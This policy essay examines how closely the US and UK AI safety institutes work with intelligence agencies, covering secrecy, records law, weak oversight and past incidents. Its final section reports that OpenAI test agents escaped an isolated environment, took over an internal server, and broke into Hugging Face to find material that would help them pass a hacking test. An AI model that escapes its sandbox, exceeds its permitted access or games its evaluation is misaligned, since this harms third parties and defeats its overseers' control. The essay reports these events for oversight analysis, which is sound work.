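In 2026 NIST renamed its AI Safety Institute Consortium, a group of about 280 companies, universities and other organisations, and split its work among six task groups. One of them works with the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, the research arm of the DNI's office, on problems such as flawed reasoning and leaks of sensitive information. The aim is to support the use of language models in intelligence analysis, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Invites New Members*. NIST disclosed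 this work, but FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* notes that the agency has not publicly shared records of the consortium's meetings or accomplishments. Without such records, outsiders will struggle to tell whether the intelligence work stays small.

The administration's June 2026 instruction that CAISI stop publishing its assessments is harder to defend. Hickok calls it censorship of a civilian body whose work is meant for the public. The instruction was too abrupt to count as mission creep, and it did not come from an intelligence agency. Growing White House influence over CAISI also threatens its independence, and the NSA did not create that threat either.

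CAISI still does some of its work in public. On 24 November, under its new name, it asked for comments on a draft guide to measuring "uplift", meaning how much AI improves what a person can do. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) gives the public until 22 February to respond.

| When | Change | How the public learned of it | Result of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
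| February 2025 | UK institute swaps "Safety" for "Security"; bias and free speech leave its remit | Minister's announcement | Open change of mission |
| June 2025 | US institute becomes CAISI | Commerce Secretary's announcement | Open change of mission |
| By April 2026 | UK intelligence services have Mythos through AISI | Press report | Possible drift, depending on how they used it |
| May 2026 | CAISI's agreements support classified testing | Announcement, partly withdrawn later | Open extension |
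| June 2026 | CAISI stops publishing assessments | Press reports | Unannounced decision |
| 2026 | NIST consortium supports AI for intelligence analysis | Announcement | Open, but hard to follow from outside |
| July 2026 | AISI moves to the Cabinet Office | Official fact sheet | Open change of department |
| Autumn 2026 | CAISI becomes CAISSI | New official name | Relabelling |

### An agency that tests what it wants to use

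The NSA has a conflict of interest that an AI institute does not share. In August 2026 its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, asked for "access to all the models" for both testing and buying. According to ExecutiveGov, that access could mean several things, including using a model that a company hosts, running one inside a government system, or testing the security of classified networks. An agency could start by testing a model and then keep using it.

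The NSA wants to be a user of AI. General Joshua Rudd, who leads both the NSA and the military's Cyber Command, set up a task force in spring 2026 to put commercial models on their most secret networks. Most of its technical experts come from the NSA's AI Security Center, according to The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top-secret networks*. Rudd also makes the determination on covered frontier models as Director of the NSA. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *NSA looks to AI to help analysts sift through vast data troves* that in September the agency's cybersecurity chief spoke of AI doing in less time what takes analysts days or weeks. The president's June memorandum also commits the government to giving national security staff the most capable models "without delay", as Ondrejka (2026), whose company sells AI software to military commands, notes with approval in *The White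 House Is Right on AI. Now Let Defenders Use It*.

Suppose the NSA relies on a model to sort intercepted messages, and its testers then find that the model is alarmingly good at hacking. A strict verdict might lead the White House to restrict the model, and the NSA would lose a useful tool, so the agency could be tempted to be lenient. Parts of the agency lost access to Mythos 5 in June after the White House imposed limits (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*). But the government can also get a covered model before other trusted partners do, so an agency that values early access could gain from a strict verdict.

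No public evidence shows that the NSA's needs have swayed a verdict in either direction, but outsiders would find it hard to tell because the threshold is secret. In August the White House excluded models with freely downloadable weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from the testing programme, which may hint at such influence. Anyone can strip the safeguards from such a model, so a programme concerned only with danger would have good reason to include it, whereas a prospective customer would have less reason because it can download the model anyway. But the White House may have wanted only to spare open developers a delay.

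A user does make a well-informed tester, and the NSA has to defend American military networks as well as attack foreign ones. The Pentagon has long faced the same problem with weapons. In 1983 Congress created a testing office there, separate from the officials who buy weapons, because programme managers tended to judge their own programmes leniently. An equivalent for AI would let the NSA advise on the tests while someone else judged the results.

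### Flaws to repair or to keep

The NSA has a similar conflict when powerful models find software flaws. It can report a flaw for repair or keep it for spying, as it did with the flaw that EternalBlue exploited. Governments call the process for making this choice an equities process, because each side has an "equity", or stake, in the decision.

The White House published the current American rules for deciding whether to disclose software flaws in November 2017. An agency that finds a new and publicly unknown flaw submits it to an NSA-run secretariat. Other agencies then have five working days to claim an interest. A board from ten departments and agencies, including Commerce, Homeland Security and the CIA, weighs how many people use the software, how likely an adversary is to find the same flaw, and what the government would lose by disclosing it. If the board chooses disclosure, officials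 aim to tell the manufacturer within seven working days. If it keeps the flaw secret, it reconsiders the decision every year. The DNI's office reported to Congress that the government disclosed 39 flaws in 2023, including ten it had earlier decided to keep.

Britain's process for deciding whether to disclose security flaws, which GCHQ described in November 2018, starts from a presumption in favour of disclosure. A technical panel from the intelligence agencies considers each flaw and sends difficult cases to a board, whose chair usually comes from the NCSC. The NCSC's chief executive chairs a further committee that oversees the process, and the Investigatory Powers Commissioner reviews it from outside. The NCSC works on cyber defence, but it is part of GCHQ. The equivalent American board has more civilian members, though the NSA handles its administration.

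AISI has no vote in the British process, and CAISI has at most an indirect voice through Commerce. The American rules also let agreements with private companies restrict what the government does with a flaw, and Executive Order 14409 attaches nondisclosure requirements to covered models. Officials could draft those requirements to protect only the developer's secrets, but careless drafting might let flaws that a model found in somebody else's software escape review. Both sets of rules also predate modern chatbots, so it is unclear whether a jailbreak counts as a flaw. An intelligence agency might want to keep a jailbreak secret, particularly if it works on a model that the agency's targets use.

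### How NIST came to endorse a suspect standard

NIST, CAISI's parent agency, has already lost public trust once through its work with the NSA, over a method for generating random numbers. Encryption depends on numbers that an eavesdropper cannot guess. In June 2006, NIST published a standard with four ways to generate them, including Dual_EC_DRBG, which the NSA had championed although it was far slower than the others.

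The method uses two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve. Multiplying a point on such a curve by a number is easy, but working out the number from the result is practically impossible. The generator starts with a secret number s and repeats these steps:

1. It multiplies P by s. The horizontal coordinate of the result becomes its new secret number, t.
2. It multiplies Q by t, drops the first 16 bits of the horizontal coordinate and outputs the rest as random bits.
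3. It puts t in the place of s and starts again.

Suppose whoever chose the points knows a number d for which P = dQ. They can take one block of output, try the 65,536 possibilities for the missing 16 bits and recover the point tQ, using a little more output to rule out wrong guesses. Multiplying by d gives d(tQ) = t(dQ) = tP, and the horizontal coordinate of tP is the generator's next secret number. They can then predict everything the generator produces, including encryption keys, while anyone who does not know d sees nothing unusual.

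The points in the standard came from the NSA. In 2004 a NIST cryptographer asked where one of them, Q, had come from. A contractor on the project replied that a more transparent choice had been possible but "NSA kyboshed this idea", and that he was not allowed to discuss it publicly. NIST went ahead with the standard and added an appendix on how users could generate their own points, but a product needed the original ones to get government certification. NIST kept the method even after two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, publicly showed in August 2007 how the trapdoor would work. They did not claim that anyone held the key.

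In September 2013 the New York Times, citing documents leaked by Edward Snowden, reported that the NSA appeared to have engineered the weakness and had become the standard's sole editor. NIST replied that it "would not deliberately weaken a cryptographic standard". Within days it advised people to stop using Dual_EC_DRBG, and in April 2014 it dropped the method from its draft revision of the standard. Reuters reported that the NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million under a contract that made the method the default in one of RSA's products. RSA denied knowingly weakening anything.

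The case against the NSA is strong but circumstantial, because nobody has publicly produced d. The damage occurred whether or not the NSA was guilty. In 2015 the network company Juniper discovered that an intruder had altered its firewall software, and researchers found that the intruder had replaced Juniper's version of Q. The intruder could then read traffic that customers thought was private. Distrust also spread to other NSA designs. In 2018 an international standards committee rejected two of its ciphers after experts from allied countries questioned the NSA's motives.

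In July 2014, after a panel of experts had reviewed what went wrong, NIST's outside advisory committee recommended that NIST hire more cryptographers, document its decisions more openly and work more closely with academics. It said NIST could still ask for the NSA's advice but had to be able to assess that advice and reject it when necessary. The committee also asked NIST to review its legal duty to consult the NSA. NIST then chose its next generation of encryption standards through an open competition, and published the first of them in 2024. Cryptographers from many countries took part, which suggests that an agency can win back technical trust if outsiders can check its work.

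Congress had tried to prevent this kind of trouble with the Computer Security Act of 1987, a response to President Reagan's 1984 decision to give the NSA a role in protecting sensitive but unclassified information. The act put NIST, then called the National Bureau of Standards, in charge of security standards for unclassified federal computers and required it to draw on the NSA's technical advice where appropriate. In 1989 the two agencies agreed to form a joint working group with three members from each, and critics warned that the NSA would dominate the group because it had far more experts.

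The 1987 act kept the decision in civilian hands but left most of the knowledge with the NSA. By the test above, Dual_EC_DRBG looks like mission creep, because a civilian standard appears to have served an unannounced intelligence purpose. Shumow and Ferguson could find the problem because NIST had published the mathematics, whereas nobody outside the government can check a classified AI benchmark that way. This difference should worry supporters of close ties.

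### The National Cyber Security Centre

The best counterexample is Britain's NCSC, which the government opened in 2016 as a public-facing part of GCHQ. It merged GCHQ's information security staff with several other teams, including a civilian emergency-response team from the Cabinet Office. Its staff publish advice for schools and small businesses, warn the public about attacks and help victims recover. In April 2020 the NCSC asked people to forward suspicious emails, and within about two months it had received a million. Some of those people probably did not know they were writing to GCHQ, but their willingness to help is still evidence that part of an intelligence agency can serve the public openly.

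A 2018 proposal tested the NCSC's independence. Its technical director, Ian Levy, wrote with a GCHQ colleague that messaging companies could silently add an official to an encrypted conversation. Levy was therefore helping to work out how the state could listen to communications while he was in charge of technical advice on keeping them safe. Apple, Google, WhatsApp and dozens of civil-liberties groups and security experts objected the next year, partly because users could no longer trust an app to tell them who was listening.

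In early 2025, the Home Office reportedly ordered Apple to provide access to encrypted backups, and Apple withdrew its strongest backup encryption from new British users. TechCrunch reported in March that the NCSC had taken down October 2024 guidance advising lawyers and others at high risk to turn that encryption on. The removal may have been innocent, since new users could no longer follow the advice, but an explanation from the NCSC would have been more reassuring.

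The NCSC is an imperfect model for an AI institute. It has had a security mandate inside GCHQ from the start, so its record cannot show whether a wider civilian mandate would survive there. People can also check much of the NCSC's advice themselves by testing whether software has the flaw described.

### The Counter Disinformation Unit

The science department that housed AISI until July 2026 also ran a unit that critics regard as a clear case of mission creep. The Counter Disinformation Unit started in 2019 in the culture department and moved to the new science department in February 2023. It originally dealt with foreign interference in European elections but expanded during the Covid lockdowns to posts by the British public, according to *UK minister defends government’s rebranded Counter Disinformation Unit* (Attenborough, 2024), which relays a Civil Service World report. The privacy campaign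 group Big Brother Watch found that the unit had monitored criticism of government policy from MPs, journalists and the group's own staff. The unit had recorded tweets in which one of those MPs, the former minister David Davis, questioned early lockdown modelling (UnHerd, 2024).

The UK government responded in June 2023 with its *Fact Sheet on the CDU and RRU*. It said the unit used public data, had "never" monitored individuals, and did not refer posts by journalists or politicians to social media companies. It also said that the companies decided whether to remove the content the unit referred, and that more than 95% of referrals since Russia's invasion of Ukraine had concerned state-backed disinformation. Officials argued that the unit was not secret, because ministers had announced it and it had come up in Parliament more than 200 times.

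Some of this is compatible with what the critics found. A unit can search for a topic without targeting anyone and still file a named MP's tweets, and a minister conceded in an answer reproduced by Parallel Parliament that the unit's material might "incidentally include personal data". Big Brother Watch's *Fact checking the Government’s ‘fact sheet’ on the Counter Disinformation Unit* (2023) counters that the unit's own reports went well beyond disinformation. Under the test above, the unit's extension to Covid was an open change because the government announced it, but its collection of lawful criticism of ministers' policies was unannounced and therefore drift.

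In April 2024 the Commons culture committee called for an independent review, according to Big Brother Watch's *MPs call for an independent review of the Counter Disinformation Unit* (2024). By then the government had renamed the unit the National Security Online Information Team. Despite its name, the team also covers public safety and false information shared without intent to harm, according to DSIT's *National Security Online Information Team* (2024). Big Brother Watch notes in *Government’s secret counter-disinformation policies revealed* (2024) that the team's internal policy hardly mentions national security. The group also found improvements. The policy forbids staff to target individuals repeatedly, and the number of posts the government flagged to platforms had fallen by 95% since the group published its investigation.

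Official scrutiny was light by comparison. Britain's data protection regulator handled its inquiry into the unit as an "incident" and closed it (letter from the ICO, 2024). The team was still operating in January 2026, according to Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence with the Minister for AI and Online Safety* (2026).

A pandemic and a loosely worded remit were enough to cause the unit's drift, even though it was part of a civilian department and answered to ministers. Cutting AISI's ties to GCHQ would therefore not by itself protect AISI from the same kind of drift. Campaigners uncovered the unit's drift by helping people request the records it held on them. The new policy tells staff to keep less personal data, which is good for privacy but leaves fewer records to request.

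## Who can check AI risk work once it is classified

Campaigners exposed the Counter Disinformation Unit's mission creep by requesting its records. An AI institute that works with an intelligence agency will hold many records that officials can refuse to release, and critics expect that the public will no longer see its findings. Defenders reply that secret work has its own overseers, who can read files closed to journalists.

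Some overseers can read classified work, but they can rarely tell the public what they found. In the United States in 2026, the White House also withheld unclassified material.

### Who can look, and what they can say afterwards

The table compares how each overseer can examine an institute's work before and after officials classify it.

| Overseer | Unclassified work | Classified work |
|---|---|---|
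| US Congress | Any member can ask questions publicly; the commerce and science committees can hold hearings | Mainly the intelligence committees, in private; members cannot repeat what they learn |
| UK Parliament | Select committees can question AISI's officials and publish the answers | The Intelligence and Security Committee, if the work is within its remit |
| Auditors | The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) and the UK National Audit Office can examine the institutes and publish reports | Cleared auditors can see some of it; they publish less |
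| US inspectors general | The Commerce Department's inspector general can investigate CAISI | They can read secret files, but the Defense Secretary can block some Pentagon inquiries |
| Courts | Judges can review decisions and order officials to release records | Judges can read secret papers in private, but usually defer to officials about the harm of releasing them |
| Journalists | Published reports, interviews and records requests | Leaks, and whatever officials declassify |
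| Outside scientists | Anyone can look for errors in a published method | Only scientists with clearance and an invitation |

Private scrutiny by legislators has a mixed record. Members of the congressional intelligence committees knew about the NSA's bulk collection of phone records years before the public did. In 2011, Senator Ron Wyden warned that Americans would be stunned and angry at how the government was interpreting the Patriot Act, but secrecy rules stopped him from explaining what he meant. The public found out from Snowden two years later. Private pressure may have worked better against a similar programme for email records. Wyden and another senator, Mark Udall, pressed the NSA for evidence that the programme was useful, and the agency closed it in 2011, though officials said they did so for operational reasons.

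The government can keep even senators' own letters partly secret. In 2021 Wyden and Martin Heinrich wrote to the heads of American intelligence, and the DNI's office later withheld parts of their letter from a privacy group, according to the Justice Department's *Project Priv. Surveillance Accountability, Inc. v. ODNI* (2025).

It is also unclear how much the intelligence committees know about AI testing. Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, was one of the five senators who asked the administration in August 2026 to explain how it limits access to advanced models. They complained of a "black-box" process, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*. Warner would have had less reason to ask if his committee had received a full account, though he may have wanted a public answer.

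Hickok objects that Executive Order 14409 gives the GAO no role and requires no unclassified summary for Congress. The GAO could still examine CAISI whenever it chose, because its power to audit federal agencies comes from statute. It would have more trouble auditing the NSA. Under a 2011 directive from the Director of National Intelligence, intelligence agencies must cooperate with the GAO but may withhold information about much of their core intelligence work.

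Inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of federal agencies, have better access to classified files. But Trump dismissed more than a dozen of them in January 2025. A federal judge later found the dismissals unlawful but reinstated no one, so the remaining inspectors may be wary of embarrassing the White House.

CISA and the NSA were among the agencies that designed the classified tests. Ordinary committees and auditors can examine CISA more easily than the NSA, but CISA is weaker. According to the Brennan Center, the administration has cut CISA's staff by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials. If CISA lacks the staff to take part fully, the NSA will probably do more of the testing.

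Classification weakens scientific criticism most of all. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told the Associated Press that a test which checks only an AI agent's final answer can miss a serious mistake along the way. For example, an agent might book the right flight after doing something harmful to get it. Flaws like this in a test are easier to find when many people can read its method. A secret benchmark has few readers, and most of them probably work for the bodies that designed it.

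Publishing everything could show attackers which techniques the government looks for, and could let a developer train a model on the test questions, which would make its score meaningless. Institutes can avoid most of these problems by publishing the scores and keeping the tasks private. In July 2026 UK AISI reported how two models with freely downloadable weights performed on hacking tasks at four levels of difficulty and in simulated networks. AISI has long worked with part of GCHQ, so its continued publishing is good evidence that an intelligence link does not by itself stop an institute from publishing. But scores for models that anyone can download are among the least sensitive results it could publish.

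### How one shared document becomes exempt

The US Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request records from a federal agency. It has nine exemptions, of which four are the most relevant here:

- Exemption 1 covers information that officials have properly classified under an executive order.
- Exemption 3 covers information that another statute protects. One such statute protects intelligence sources and methods. Another, the National Security Agency Act of 1959, protects information about the NSA's activities, even if it is unclassified.
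- Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential business information, which a developer's model is full of.
- Exemption 5 covers privileged government documents, such as the advice that officials exchange before a decision.

An agency that withholds part of a record must release the rest if it can reasonably separate the two.

The NSA has already used the 1959 act to refuse a records request involving a technology company. After hackers attacked Google in 2010, the privacy group EPIC asked the NSA for records of any cybersecurity agreement between the agency and Google. The NSA refused to confirm or deny that it had any. In 2012 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the refusal, because even admitting that such records existed could reveal something about the NSA's activities. The NSA could easily respond the same way to a request about its role in testing a particular AI model.

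Britain's equivalent is broader. The Freedom of Information Act 2000 does not cover GCHQ, MI5 or MI6. Section 23 also exempts information held by other public authorities if one of these agencies supplied it, "directly or indirectly", or if it relates to one of them. The exemption applies even if the information isn't sensitive, and it is absolute, so officials don't have to weigh the public interest in release. A minister can certify that the exemption applies, and a requester can challenge the certificate only before a tribunal.

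Suppose AISI writes a 12-page report on whether a chatbot could help someone break into hospital networks. Ten pages describe AISI's own tests, one page written by the NCSC covers the flaws that criminals currently exploit, and one page records a meeting with GCHQ. A journalist asks for the report.

The NCSC is part of GCHQ, so officials can withhold its page under section 23 even if the NCSC has published the same advice on its website. They can also withhold the page about the meeting, because it relates to GCHQ. If AISI has paraphrased the NCSC's advice in its own conclusions, the paraphrase is exempt too, because the information came indirectly from GCHQ. The other ten pages are not exempt just because they are attached to the NCSC's page. But if GCHQ helped choose the tests, officials could argue that those pages also relate to GCHQ, and tribunals have read "relates to" broadly.

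Where section 23 does not apply, officials can use section 24, which covers information they need to withhold to safeguard national security. This exemption does require them to weigh the public interest. They may cite the two sections as alternatives without saying which one applies, so that a refusal does not reveal whether an intelligence agency was involved. The journalist might therefore receive a redacted report and still not learn whether GCHQ had anything to do with it.

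Under American law, officials could withhold a similar page supplied by the NSA, but they would have to release whatever they could reasonably separate from it. In either country, an institute can make its work easier to check by keeping an agency's contributions in a separate annex. A document that mixes the two is easier to withhold, even if the institute mixed them only for convenience.

### What the White House withheld in 2026

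CAISI used to publish much of what it learned, including research on the Chinese company DeepSeek that described security flaws businesses could avoid. A week after Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while the administration carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarises the Journal's report, names Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, as one of those officials. The instruction came amid fears that people would use models such as Mythos for cyber attacks or biological weapons. The Journal also reported a rivalry inside the administration, where some officials thought the order gave a new group work CAISI was already doing. The Journal expected CAISI to keep testing models and working with other agencies.

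Both parties objected. On 30 June the Republican senator Ted Budd asked the White House to let CAISI publish again "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Budd praised the NSA's expertise and wanted it to work with CAISI, so he saw no conflict between close ties with the NSA and public reports.

After the halt, CAISI still released the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) in July, on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. But it reportedly stopped publishing findings about how Chinese models spread propaganda and censor answers, although the administration had told it in the AI Action Plan to study this and publish where appropriate. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on 13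 August to justify blocking the reports, removing the page on CAISI's testing agreements and ousting two directors.

Trump's order called for a testing framework that sets out how companies hand over models and what the government may do with them. The order makes the benchmark and threshold secret but does not classify the framework. On 3 August an official said the framework was complete but would not say what was in it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) quotes the official as saying that "just because things are unclassified" did not mean the White House would "broadcast them to everyone". The next day, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would see the details.

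Even those companies could not keep copies of the final text. White House officials presented it at a meeting in early August but did not let anyone scan or photograph it, so the companies now largely rely on memory, according to Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026). The public knows about the framework from unnamed sources, who told Axios for *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either term.

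Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the framework under FOIA on 7 August and sued four agencies on 1 September. Its *Complaint* (2026) seeks the framework's text, the names of those taking part, and the criteria for deciding who gets early access to models, but not the classified benchmark or threshold. The group argues that Congress cannot oversee a programme whose terms it has not seen, and that courts "cannot review action they cannot identify". The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the National Cyber Director's office later declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

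More than two dozen organisations from the left and right also urged the White House to publish the framework (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). Two Democratic senators asked how far the industry had influenced it (Gold, 2026, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*). On 13 October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what was still unknown, including whether the framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The answer matters in Britain because AISI can only test models that companies agree to give it.

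Congress has some leverage. In July the White House launched Gold Eagle, the AI cybersecurity clearinghouse. According to Protect Democracy, a senior official admitted that it would be "fundamentally challenged" if Congress did not renew the legal protections in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act. Members could demand to see the terms on which companies take part before voting to renew the protections.

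### Secrecy that security requires and secrecy that officials choose

Intelligence work requires secrecy when publication would help an adversary, for example by revealing an attack technique, an informant or a hack that the government cannot detect. The classified benchmark meets this condition, as Hickok accepts. The case for keeping the framework secret is weaker, since officials left it unclassified and went through it with companies while refusing to show it to the public. They might have a case for hiding the names of early-access partners, whom a foreign spy could target, but it is hard to see how explaining a developer's right to appeal would help an adversary.

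Michelle De Mooy, an AI policy consultant, gives a more precise test in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026). She concedes that it is reasonable in principle for a government to review powerful models before release, since it has done this with other technologies that have both civilian and military uses. But she distinguishes a governance process from reserved discretion. A governance process has published thresholds, time limits, outcomes that outsiders can understand, and someone accountable for them. Under reserved discretion, a company's treatment depends on its relationships with officials and often on politics.

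Her distinction allows a good deal of secrecy. American export controls have long included public thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key, while the government has kept its methods of assessment classified. A company could tell whether the rules applied to it without learning how officials would test its product. De Mooy would likewise let the government hide specific technical findings, but not "the existence, duration, or outcome" of a review.

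By this standard, the publicly visible part of American testing in the summer of 2026 looked more like reserved discretion. De Mooy found that the delay to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 left unclear when the order's 30-day period starts, what justifies extending it and what happens when it ends. About 100 organisations had early access to models, and nobody had published the criteria for choosing those organisations. The framework may answer some of these questions, but companies outside the process cannot find out whether it does.

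Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* offers the less suspicious explanation that the government has little to hide so far. On this view, private companies know far more than officials about AI safety, and the framework mainly gives the government a head start on new hacking capabilities, which it would want to keep private anyway. The vague definitions that sources described to Axios make this plausible, but if the framework contains little, publishing it would do little harm.

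The June halt is harder to judge. A short pause while officials set up a new testing system is defensible, especially for reports on dangerous capabilities. But in November the Associated Press still described CAISI as having stopped publishing its research, and findings about Chinese propaganda would not help anyone carry out a cyberattack. This suggests that security was not the only reason. Politics or neglect may also explain the halt, since CAISI has had no permanent director since July and may have struggled to get reports approved.

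None of the published reporting shows an intelligence agency ordering the halt or withholding the framework. Cairncross works for the White House, so the critics' best recent examples of secrecy are stronger evidence against the White House than against the intelligence link. But the two are connected. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center told the Associated Press that putting Clayton and Emil Michael in charge shows how the administration treats model safety as a national security matter needing executive discretion and secrecy. An official who wants to avoid scrutiny for political reasons can do so more easily if everyone already regards the subject as a security matter.

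### CAISI's informal line to the White House

Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) describes a request that CAISI report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear that White House staff could change or play down the centre's findings to suit the technology industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring CAISI more attention and perhaps more money, both of which it badly needs.

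An informal line makes it harder to tell who is responsible for a decision. If CAISI cancels a report, Lutnick can tell Congress that the White House wanted it canceled, and the White House can reply that CAISI belongs to Commerce. A phone call also leaves fewer records than a written instruction.

The records that do exist may be harder to obtain, even if they are unclassified. Exemption 5 includes the presidential communications privilege, which protects communications with the president and his close advisers. In January 2025, the D.C. Circuit explained that a document an agency sent to the president's office can keep this privilege even if it passed through several officials first. The privilege covers the whole document, including a final version. At an earlier stage of litigation over records requests, the Treasury and two other departments withheld every page of plans they had submitted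 to the White House (*America First Legal Foundation v. U.S. Department of Agriculture*, D.D.C. 2023).

CAISI's ordinary test reports would not gain this protection just because someone in the White House read them. The privilege depends on who asked for a document and whether it helped them advise the president. FOIA also applies to the National Cyber Director's office and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, the offices of the two men who help manage CAISI. The National Cyber Director's office proposed its first FOIA rules only in March 2026, in *Implementing the Freedom of Information Act and Privacy Act* (2026).

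### Whether the intelligence watchdogs reach the institutes

Defenders of these links can point out that intelligence agencies have specialist watchdogs, which a civilian institute lacks. In the United States, the best-known independent one is the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a five-member body that can read classified material and publish its conclusions. For example, in its 2014 report on the NSA's bulk collection of phone records, a majority found that the programme lacked an adequate legal basis, and the Board identified no case in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a counter-terrorism investigation.

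The Board lost its quorum in January 2025, when Trump removed its three Democratic members and left one Republican. A judge ruled in May that two of the removals were unlawful, but an appeals court blocked the two members' reinstatement. Without a quorum, staff can finish work that members have already approved, but nobody can open a new investigation in the Board's name. Even with new appointments, the Board would not have much say over CAISI, because its legal mandate is to review the government's counterterrorism work. It could examine an AI tool that the NSA uses to find terrorists, but it would struggle to justify an inquiry into how the NSA decides that a commercial model is good at hacking.

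Britain's oversight bodies are stronger, but they have a similar gap. The Intelligence and Security Committee has nine members, drawn from both houses of Parliament. Under the Justice and Security Act 2013, it oversees MI5, MI6 and GCHQ, along with other security work listed in a memorandum agreed with the prime minister, traditionally defence intelligence and parts of the Home Office and Cabinet Office. AISI is now in the Cabinet Office, but this does not bring it within the committee's remit, because the memorandum lists particular teams and not the whole department. The committee has complained for years that ministers give security work to ordinary departments without updating the memorandum.

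The committee can still ask GCHQ what its staff do with AISI, what they receive and whether they use Mythos for their own operations. It could not examine AISI's priorities in the same way unless the prime minister agreed to extend the memorandum. The prime minister can also require the committee to leave sensitive material out of its published reports.

The Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge, has a narrower job. He and his inspectors check how public bodies use powers such as interception and hacking, and his fellow commissioners approve the most intrusive warrants. AISI has no such powers, so he has no reason to inspect it. The prime minister can direct him to review other aspects of an intelligence agency's work, but AISI is not one. But if AISI gave GCHQ a large set of users' chats, GCHQ would probably need a warrant to keep and search them, and the commissioner could then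 examine what GCHQ did with them.

People who suspect British agencies of spying on them can also complain to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which can examine secret evidence. Complainants don't need proof of surveillance, which is a lower bar than the US Supreme Court set in *Clapper*. But the tribunal deals with surveillance and other wrongs against individuals, so it would not consider whether AISI had wrongly judged a model to be safe.

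These bodies could therefore catch some misuse of personal data, but nobody designed them to find a bad test, a suppressed warning or an institute that has quietly abandoned half its programme. The institutes had little formal oversight even before they grew close to intelligence agencies. No law sets out CAISI's responsibilities, as Transformer points out, so Congress has never told it what it must publish, and Cairncross and his colleagues could stop its reports without a change in the law. AISI has no founding statute either, and still publishes largely because ministers and its own leaders want it to.

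## How far real incidents have turned on intelligence ties

Supporters of close ties accept some extra secrecy because they expect the ties to help in an emergency. A few recent incidents allow a rough test of that expectation, based on who noticed each one first, who held the decisive information, how long the government took to find out, and what a link to an intelligence agency added or could have added.

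### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure how well its models could hack. It had meant to keep the agents in an isolated environment, but they got onto the internet and searched Hugging Face's systems for material that would help them pass the test.

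Hugging Face was the first to notice that an autonomous AI system had attacked it. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes how the company's own monitoring caught the attack. By then the company had told law enforcement, but it did not know whose system it was.

OpenAI had missed several warnings. It later reported that around 26 May an internal team saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about a hacking test, and the staff on call advised that nobody needed to stop the test. On 5 July responders discovered that agents had taken control of an internal server and took the server offline. The hacking tests resumed two days later. In *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, Metz and Stone quote the company's admission that some of these signals "could have triggered an earlier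 response".

The two companies solved the case by comparing records. After another alert on 19 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face login details among files that its agents had saved. It contacted Hugging Face on 20 July and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of those login details because of the attack. Hugging Face's investigation had also found the name of an OpenAI server. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned it was responsible only through this contact. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that OpenAI told the public the next day, five days after Hugging Face had.

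The government therefore learned of the attack from Hugging Face by 16 July, and learned who the attacker was some days later. OpenAI had been in contact with the US government since learning of the breach, according to an unnamed person quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI models carry out hack in hours that may usually take weeks*. CNA's *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue* reports that Michael Kratsios, the president's technology adviser, had been briefed by 23 July. None of these accounts describes an intelligence agency helping to solve the case.

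An intelligence link would probably not have identified the attacker sooner. Foreign intelligence agencies look for foreign adversaries, and the evidence was in the logs of two American companies. An agency might still have told officials that it saw no sign of a foreign state, which would have made a response against the wrong country less likely. Hugging Face could also have benefited from official help. Safeguards on the commercial AI models it first tried blocked its analysis of the attack because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so it used a freely downloadable Chinese model. A government office with good contacts at the AI companies could have arranged access to a less restricted commercial model, but a civilian office could have done this just as well.

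OpenAI already had agreements with both AI institutes. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent and combined them with another technique into an attack that worked about half the time. This testing made the product safer, but it did not alert either government to what was happening inside OpenAI's laboratory a year later. The model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so pre-release tests could easily have missed it. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* raises a similar doubt about whether Europe's reporting rules apply to that model.

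A duty to report would not have fully solved the problem either. The people who saw the warning signs in May and June did not grasp how serious they were, and they probably would not have reported something they did not think worth stopping.

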